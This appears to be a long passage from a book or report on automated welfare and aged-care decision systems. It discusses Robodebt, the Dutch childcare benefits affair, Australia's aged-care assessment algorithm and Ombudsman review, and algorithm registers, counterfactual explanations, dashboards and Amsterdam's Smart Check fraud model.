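Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with the yearly income on their tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply details explaining the difference, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and used that fortnightly average to calculate a debt.

An invented student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaged over the whole year, his income is A$500 a fortnight, even though he earned nothing in the 13 fortnights when he claimed benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, the software calculates that the agency overpaid him by A$175 each fortnight. It sends him a bill for A$2,275, although he owes nothing. Ruth's agency made a similar mistake when it averaged her income over three months,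 but she could at least find a recent payslip. Under Robodebt, the agency asked people for payslips that were often several years old.

The full online scheme began in 2016, and complaints soon followed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on it, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*. The office criticised unclear letters, an online system that people found hard to use, poor access to help and inadequate planning. The government accepted all eight of its recommendations.

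These changes made it easier for people to respond to a debt notice, but the scheme could still charge those who had no payslips. The Ombudsman had not decided whether the law allowed the agency to create a debt from an average, and had said it was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the agency had at the time. The government could therefore cite the report in the scheme's defence. The office's follow-up in April 2019 reported progress on the recommendations, but the averaging continued.

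Government lawyers had doubted the legal basis of such debts as early as 2014. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The power to demand documents is much less useful if an agency hides an important one, so the commission recommended that agencies be legally required to help the Ombudsman.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings or apply them to other people. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few others learned of them.

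The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had billed. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million for about 470,000 debts, and it later paid compensation through a class action. The Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

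### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. In 2014 it suspected fraud at a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of parents who used the agency, without properly investigating each family.

The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, examined the treatment of 232 of these families in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"), published in August 2017. He found that the tax authority had been disproportionately harsh. It had stopped their money without good reasons, demanded evidence without explaining what was missing and taken far too long to answer their objections. He recommended that it apologise to the families and compensate them. The tax authority promised to improve its procedures but did not compensate the families at the time.

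Van Zutphen had correctly identified the injustice, but only for one group of families. Many thousands of others were in trouble because of how the authority applied the law. If a parent had received €9,000 and could not prove that she had paid her own €300 share of the costs, the authority could demand the whole €9,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

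Software had a smaller role here than in Robodebt. A risk model that treated non-Dutch nationality as one sign of risk helped select applications for checks. But officials took part in the decisions, including those about the 232 families, and this did not protect the parents.

As in Australia, someone inside the government saw the problem early. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

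| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Focus of the 2017 report | How the agency communicated with people and ran the scheme | How the tax authority treated 232 families |
| Government's response | Accepted all eight recommendations | Promised better procedures, did not pay compensation |
| What continued | Debts based on average income | Demands to repay the full allowance over small faults |
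| What ended the practice | A court case that the government conceded | A change in the Council of State's case law, then political pressure |

The Dutch government rejected the most important remedy, so giving the ombudsman binding powers would have helped those 232 families more than two years earlier. In Australia, the government accepted everything the Ombudsman asked for in the 2017 Robodebt report, which made the report a complete success by the usual measure of uptake, so binding powers would have changed little.

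### An algorithm with the final say on home care

Australia now has another disputed system, and this time the Ombudsman has challenged its main design decision. Since 1 November 2025 an algorithm has set the funding that older people receive under Support at Home, the federal home-care program. An assessor visits or telephones the person, asks about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels and another rates how urgently the person needs help, and the assessor cannot change either result.

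The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. Unlike with a machine-learning model whose reasoning even its makers struggle to follow, the department could in principle publish every rule, and anyone with a person's answers could work out the result.

The department had originally planned to let assessors override the algorithm. Early official guidance promised this, but the option disappeared before the tool went live, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports, from a Senate hearing in April 2026, that the decision to remove it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Officials were still preparing their explanation shortly before the launch. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the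 Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information, include an email of 14 October 2025 headed "Dot points on override" and marked as highly important.

At the same hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the result and the tool did not use their written observations. The question was fair, because an assessor may notice things that the form does not capture, especially when visiting someone at home rather than telephoning.

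In *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petitioner writes that her partner, who has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking, was on the third of four levels under the old program. The algorithm chose the third of eight, which came with much less support. The petition gives only her account, but an assessor might want to intervene in a case like this.

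### What the review figures mean

Requests for review rose sharply under the new system. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a statement by an opposition MP, reports figures that officials gave to the Senate. There were 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, a rise from about 14 a month to almost 200.

By early June 2026, according to Liao, the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. The table gives the results.

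| Result | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

When reviewers ruled on a case, they changed 132 of 224 decisions (59%) and affirmed the rest. Only 22% of all finalised requests led to a change, and this figure is the better guide to what a person who asked for a review could expect.

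The listed results add up to 541, which leaves 65 requests unaccounted for. If all 65 also ended in a ruling, the share of changed decisions could be from 46% to 68%. Another 383 requests were still pending.

More than a third of the finalised requests ended in withdrawal, but the figures do not include the reasons. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment solved the problem. Others may have given up, moved into residential care or died. Some of the 102 requests without legal standing could have come from relatives who had no authority to apply. Asking these people what happened would help an agency learn from its reviews.

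Neither 59% nor 22% is the tool's error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, it would have completed about 83,000 in five months, and the 989 requests would have come from roughly 1.2% of the people assessed. The rest may have been satisfied, or too ill or tired to object. As with the South African grants, only carefully reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions could distinguish between these explanations.

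The changes also do not show which part of the process failed. If reviewers had to use the same algorithm, they probably changed most results by correcting the answers entered into it. A high rate of changes would then suggest poor assessments, and the review would not correct a fault in the algorithm's rules.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) objected that the office was examining complaints about the tool rather than the tool itself. A week later, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described an investigation into how the government used the tool, which is closer to what followed.

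The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how a person's answers led to a funding level, and without more openness the tool was a "technological black box".

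He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was that people affected by automated decisions should be able to seek review and should get explanations in plain language, and that the business rules and algorithms should be publicly available. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks earlier. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether independent specialists would be able to use it to recalculate people's results. Recalculation is a sensible test because if an expert enters the petitioner's partner's answers and gets a different level, something has gone wrong, whereas getting the same level would mean the dispute is about the rules.

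His main recommendation was to change the law so that the delegate, the official who formally makes the decision, could substitute another result when the algorithm's is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. It could not have changed the law by itself, but it could have supported the change.

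The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so HelloCare's objection in April was partly right. The finding that the department acted unreasonably is based on the missing override and the lack of openness, and it would hold even if the algorithm were usually accurate.

Other evidence that the tool makes mistakes is worrying but incomplete. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reported that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers earn more when clients have more funding, and nobody knows how many cases these examples were drawn from. HelloCare (2026) reported in June that a professional society for geriatric medicine had called the tool "unsafe", and that an expert who had helped design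 it reacted with "fury".

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool as a problem, along with co-payments, higher prices and too much reliance on hardship schemes. The Inspector-General believes these problems too often speed up people's decline and send them into residential care or hospital. That would also cost the government more, although nobody has separated the tool's effect from the effects of the other problems.

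### The case for consistency

The department has a serious argument for taking the decision away from assessors. Money for aged care is limited, and a standard method should give people with the same needs the same support wherever they live. Assessors disagree, and some relatives are better at persuading them. The minister, Sam Rae, has said that the previous system misallocated A$4 billion. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* accepts that this may be true but argues that people still need to be able to understand and contest a decision.

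An algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but that result can be consistently wrong if the answers leave out something important. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect how quickly they were getting worse.

The tool also depends on human judgement more than its defenders suggest. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts estimated how much support people with various answers would need, and that these estimates helped to set the levels. The experts could disagree. The tool also combines 11 separate tests, each with an error rate. If each test had a 5% chance of error, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong for 43% of people (1 − 0.95¹¹). Many of those errors would be too small to change the funding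 level, but the calculation shows why combining 11 fairly accurate tests does not guarantee a reliable total. No study has established how well the combined result predicts the services people need.

The department told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the funding algorithm. Critics say the department never trialled the algorithm before the launch. Both claims can be true, because testing the questions does not show what happens when an algorithm turns the answers into a final decision that nobody can change. The Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

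### Four ways to change a result

Pressure from opposition parties and care organisations has led the government to start allowing some human intervention. The proposals differ mainly in who can change the result.

| Proposal | Who changes the result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of errors | The algorithm, after an assessor corrects the answers | In use since June |
| Route for exceptional circumstances | The head of the department, under the minister's July plan | Expected in January 2027 |
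| Override bill | A qualified assessor | Passed by the Senate, not by the House |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The delegate who makes the decision | "Noted" by the department |

The first change lets a delegate send an assessment back if it contains a mistake. HelloCare reported that, before this, correcting a simple data-entry error could require a 90-day appeal. The change would have been enough for Ruth, whose file had a wrong income figure, but it does not help people whose answers are all correct and whose condition the questions do not capture.

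The override bill, which goes furthest, would let assessors vary the result, require decision letters to explain how the department used the tool, and give everyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm was wrong. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records that the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock co-sponsored the bill. It passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, and the petition accuses the government of blocking the bill there.

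Rae said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. The risk of delay deserves attention, since about 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. But the cost estimate is hard to reconcile with Rae's claim that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". If an override added A$20,000 a year to someone's funding, A$6 billion would pay for 300,000 person-years of extra care. Either Rae expected assessors to use the override very often, perhaps where it was not justified, or he thought the tool underestimated many people's needs.

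The cost also depends on whether overrides can lower funding as well as raise it. Aged Care Insite describes the bill as covering cases in which the tool has set a person's needs or priority too low. Overrides that can only raise funding will always increase spending, and they cannot correct the overpayments the government says it wants to prevent. An override that worked in both directions, with a written reason and regular checks on how each assessor used it, would address more of the department's argument.

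On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae promised his own solution, under which a delegate could send an unusual case to the head of the department, who could use their discretion. This appears to have led to the route for exceptional circumstances that the government expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of the funding and priority algorithms should also report in the first half of 2027. It could ask clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, then compare their assessments with those results, which the Ombudsman did not do.

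Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the escalation plan "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and the government to clarify how people could appeal. The appeal route matters because, as Rae described the plan in July, the delegate decides whether to escalate a case. An older person whose delegate sees nothing exceptional would still have only the ordinary review.

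## Public registers, explanations and dashboards

Governments can publish a lot about their software without enabling anyone to find mistakes. Australia's health department has published information about its aged care algorithm, but it is not yet clear whether specialists can use that information to check anyone's result.

An agency can be open about an automated system in three ways. A register entry describes the system, including its purpose and the data it uses. An explanation covers one person's result. Regularly updated figures show how often the system is wrong, how often officials override it and how appeals end. Ruth Daly could learn from a register that her agency's software averages three months of pay, from an explanation that her average was €1,900, and from the figures that, say, four in ten appeals about income succeed. The explanation would help her most, while a journalist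 or member of parliament would get more from the figures.

### What a register entry contains

The Dutch government launched its national algorithm register on 21 December 2022. According to the government website NL Digital Government, the register is meant to make information about the use and outcomes of algorithms accessible so that citizens can monitor the government critically.

One of Amsterdam's entries in the Algorithm Register describes software that handles applications for income support from self-employed people. The software compares the answers on the application form with data from other sources. If they match, and the applicant expects to earn enough again within six months, it grants the benefit without an employee's involvement. This happens with about 5% of applications. A shop owner could work out from the entry that a mismatch would prevent an automatic grant, but not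 which record failed to match or how often such records are wrong.

The municipality of Oirschot provides much less. Its Algorithm Register entry, *Awarding benefit participation act*, covers an algorithm that works out which benefit rate applies to a resident. Oirschot classified it as high-risk but left the fields for its goal, data and risk management empty. The entry was last edited in June 2024, when the system was still in development. It contains almost no information beyond an assurance that an employee makes the final decision, which means little without an account of what the employee checks.

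The UK's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing tools that public bodies use. An early record covers a Food Standards Agency tool that predicts which food businesses are likely to have poor hygiene, so that councils can inspect them first. The template includes a field for how people can appeal or request a review, but none for how many appeals or reviews succeed.

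### How much the Dutch register covers

On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, 40% more than in July 2025. Only 41 concerned high-risk AI systems. Eleven of the 12 provinces had published something, compared with two of the 25 regional health services.

Cities also differ widely in how many algorithms they register. In June 2026 the ten largest municipalities had 240 entries between them, of which Amsterdam had 69 and Breda two. The register doesn't record how many algorithms are in use, so it can't show whether Breda uses fewer algorithms or has registered a smaller share of them. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) used the register to help check whether these ten municipalities comply with data protection law.

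The Netherlands Court of Audit counted the AI systems in central government and how many of them were in the public register. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, about 22, were registered. The 5% figure overstates the problem, because 167 of the systems were experimental and not every system has to be registered. But even if all 22 registered systems were past the experimental stage, they would make up only about 8% of the non-experimental total. The register has grown considerably since then.

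DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the court's spokesman, Ewout Irrgang, saw a "drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because a low classification lets an organisation avoid strict EU rules. A low classification also weakens the case for registering the system. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority called for compulsory registration by government organisations (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, 2025). This would improve coverage, but Oirschot's nearly empty entry would still comply unless the rules also specified what an entry must contain.

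### A true explanation that hides a mistake

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the person to get another result. For example, it might tell someone who was refused a loan that they would have been approved if their income had been $5,000 higher. A program can produce such an explanation by varying the inputs until the result changes, usually looking for the smallest change that works. This takes little effort because nobody has to understand the model's inner workings.

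Suppose Peter Novak applies for a benefit with an income limit of €1,500 a month, plus €300 for each child who lives with the applicant. Peter earns €1,650 a month and his daughter lives with him, so his limit is €1,800 and he qualifies. But the population register still lists her at her mother's address, so the software applies the €1,500 limit and refuses him. The letter says he would have qualified if he earned €150 less.

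The explanation is true. Peter gives up some shifts so that he earns €1,500, applies again and gets the benefit. But he has lost €1,800 a year in wages to meet a limit that never applied to him, and his file still doesn't list his child.

He would also have qualified with one child in the household. Telling him this would have exposed the mistake at once, but a program that looks for changes a person can make is unlikely to suggest it. The table compares what the agency could have put in the letter.

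| Information in the letter | What Peter can do with it |
|---|---|
| An income €150 lower would have qualified | Reduce his hours; the mistake remains |
| His income limit was €1,500 | Spot the mistake only if he knows that children raise the limit |
| One child in the household would have changed the result | See the mistake and that it mattered |
| The file shows an income of €1,650 and no children | See the mistake, but not that it mattered |
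| The file and the full rule | See both, and work out the correct result himself |

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would notice the error if the bank told her which ratio it would have accepted, because she can calculate her own. Ruth would notice for the same reason if her letter gave the €1,500 limit. But nothing ensures that an applicant receives the counterfactual that exposes the error, so Huang and Grote recommend the simpler approach of showing people their data and asking whether it is right.

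Discrimination is harder to detect from counterfactual explanations. In one example, a rejected job applicant would still have been rejected if she had been white or if she had been a man, but would have got an interview if she had been a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. With *n* suspect characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can easily pick ones that don't reveal discrimination.

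### Evidence to start a review and evidence to win it

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that a review should begin. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard.

Peter would respond by pointing out that his daughter lives with him but the file shows no children. To win, he would probably need proof, such as a letter from her school, and the agency would have to apply the rule again, counting one child. An agency that demands the proof before opening a review shuts out people who have a good case but need help finding the documents.

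Freiesleben and colleagues show why an odd counterfactual seldom justifies reversing a decision. A fraud model might flag a 40-year-old woman but clear an otherwise identical 41-year-old. If the two deserve the same result, the model is wrong about one of them, but it may be wrong about the 41-year-old. They call such a decision "somewhere contestable". Most models make some errors, so this is only weak evidence that the model was wrong about the 40-year-old.

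Disagreement between equally good models is stronger evidence. Suppose the agency trains 100 fraud models on the same data, with equally defensible settings and about equal accuracy, and 70 flag the woman while 30 clear her. Whichever answer her data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, this minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares. The calculation assumes that her data are correct, so it would not help Peter, because every model that received "no children" could refuse him.

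Both papers propose letting people ask the system their own questions. Peter could change the number of children from zero to one and see the refusal become a grant. Huang and Grote accept the need to limit the number of questions, because someone who asks enough may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information. This is less of a worry for benefit rules that are already public than for a fraud model.

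Many people would not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, who could help them as a case manager helped the Boston housing applicant who won her appeal. They concede that this costs money, and that people who understand a system can also manipulate it, which tends to favour those who are already better off.

### Explanations and trust

An explanation can also make people trust a decision more, whether or not it helps them challenge it. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two elements of transparency: access to the algorithm and an explanation of its decisions. One experimental scenario was a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and the other was suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot.

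Explaining a decision affected trust more than giving people access to the algorithm did. Some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker, not just the algorithm. The results were not robust across the two scenarios, so they do not support a general rule about how much an explanation helps. They suggest, however, that putting an algorithm online will reassure people less than giving them reasons for the decision.

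Fang, Zhou and Chen's *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (2025) repeated the research in China. Explanation again increased trust, but access also mattered. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed on its page *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

Newer experiments raise the possibility that the content of an explanation hardly matters. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested specific instructions for getting the desired result, similar to the advice in Peter's letter. Explanations of any form increased trust and trust-related behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain. If so, Peter's misleading letter could have reassured him as much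 as a good one.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation is available can give people a false sense that they understand an algorithm, which can lead them to rely on it without good reason. Their work is in consumer psychology, and someone who has just lost a benefit may read an explanation more carefully. But a public register could plausibly increase confidence among people who have never opened it.

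The US job seekers' choices showed that people want explanations, but a rise in trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, because a good explanation should make people less confident in wrong decisions as well as more confident in correct ones. A better experiment would give participants refusal letters, some based on wrong data, and count how many found the error.

### What a useful dashboard would contain

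An explainability dashboard is a public page that shows how a system decides, how well it performs and, in some designs, how appeals were resolved. Most such dashboards are still proposals. The Dutch register's dashboard counts entries and organisations but has no figures on errors, overrides or appeals. No government appears to publish all of these together for a benefit or visa system.

The Scottish ombudsman and Canada's Social Security Tribunal publish the results of reviews but don't break them down by software.

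Some agencies may not have the figures to publish. Open State Foundation's *Whitepaper 5 sterren model* (2024), which proposes a five-star scale for algorithm transparency, cites a Court of Audit finding that more than a third of the organisations studied did not know whether their system was performing properly.

Each quarter, a benefit agency could publish figures like the invented ones below, along with the rules and a dated list of changes to the software.

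| Figure for the quarter | Number |
|---|---|
| Refusals sent | 10,000 |
| Refusals that officials overrode before sending | 300 |
| Appeals lodged against the quarter's refusals | 500 |
| Appeals decided so far | 350 |
| Decisions changed on appeal | 140 |
| Changes because the software had counted a one-off payment | 60 |
| Unchallenged refusals rechecked at random, with new enquiries | 400 |
| Wrong refusals found in the recheck | 32 |
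| Refusals reopened without an appeal | 0 |

Although 40% of appeals succeeded, most wrong refusals were never corrected. Appeals corrected 140, but the recheck found that 8% of unchallenged refusals were also wrong. Applied to the 9,500 people who did not appeal, that is about 760 wrong refusals, or roughly 500 to 1,000 allowing for sampling error. The agency had also made the same mistake about one-off payments 60 times without reopening any other cases, and a parliamentary committee could usefully ask why.

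The recheck matters because an agency could improve most of the other figures without improving its decisions. For example, making the appeal form harder to find would reduce both appeals and changed decisions. Breaking the figures down by group would help reveal discrimination, although the agency would have to withhold very small numbers to protect privacy.

A web page would still not reach many of the people it concerns. Perera found that unequal digital access came up in 29 of the 45 Sri Lankan interviews, and one interviewee described going to "a shop that does internet". The agency could print the two or three most useful figures, such as the success rate and the usual waiting time, in every refusal letter.

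### The case for justifying the whole system

Dashboard figures can show how often a system fails by its own standards, but someone also has to justify those standards. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the public needs this justification more than it needs explanations of individual results.

One argument is that explanations can increase the state's power over people. If a child protection algorithm showed parents what would lower their risk score, they might feel forced to move house or start treatment without being able to question the advice. Publishing technical details makes most people dependent on experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that built the system.

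Pamuk lists five things a government could justify: an individual result, the decision rule, the goal the system optimises, how developers trained it and how well that worked, and the system's effects on society. Counterfactuals and technical disclosure mainly address the result and the rule. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three in public, in language people understand, and to face political consequences if the defence fails.

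The main example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in the UK after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. One of them could have learned from a counterfactual explanation that a higher ranking would have helped, but not that the government had chosen to limit grade inflation by keeping results close to past averages, or whom that choice harmed. Once officials explained this, people could hold them responsible, and two senior officials resigned.

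Pamuk argues that the government's explanations triggered the protests. The grades themselves were probably much of the cause, since thousands of students received them at the same time and could compare them. When an agency refuses people a benefit one at a time, they have no similar chance to compare, which is a reason to publish figures that let them see a common pattern.

Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool is a harder case for supporters of technical transparency. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Some think staff reduced racial disparities only because they distrusted the tool's scores. In Pamuk's view, county officials never properly defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

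Pamuk accepts that public justification works only if people pay attention and can punish officials who fail them. Public justification also would not get Peter his benefit, because Parliament could debate the income limit thoroughly and approve it while the register still had his daughter at the wrong address. Huang and Grote object that approaches concerned only with a system's effects on society leave out the individual's ability to act, which is a good reason to provide both public justification and individual appeals.

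### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to justify a system before relying on it. In 2021 the city began testing whether AI could detect welfare fraud ethically and effectively. The resulting system, Smart Check, gave each welfare application a risk score based on information such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and previous claims, according to the Max Planck Society. Staff then investigated the applications with high scores.

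The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. The entry's automatic English translation mislabels the applications the tool checks as "life support" applications, so it is unlikely to help an immigrant who cannot read Dutch.

Amsterdam also consulted critics. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner, had advised the city informally for almost two years. He was astonished to hear that it planned to assess every welfare application with an algorithm. The city later disclosed several versions of the model and data on real applications, so outsiders could examine how the model's behaviour had changed.

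After tests revealed bias, Amsterdam revised the model. It then tried the new version on real applications, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. The city's register gives September 2023 as the end date. The Max Planck Society's press release puts the suspension in 2025, but the register is more likely to be right.

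Smart Check was stopped because of a comparison of results across groups during a limited trial. A woman who received an explanation of her own score could not have made that comparison.

The openness let outside investigators study the model in detail, but it did less for the applicants the model flagged. According to a Max Planck Society press release, they often received no clear reason and had no effective way to contest the suspicion. The release gets the date wrong, so this claim warrants some caution.
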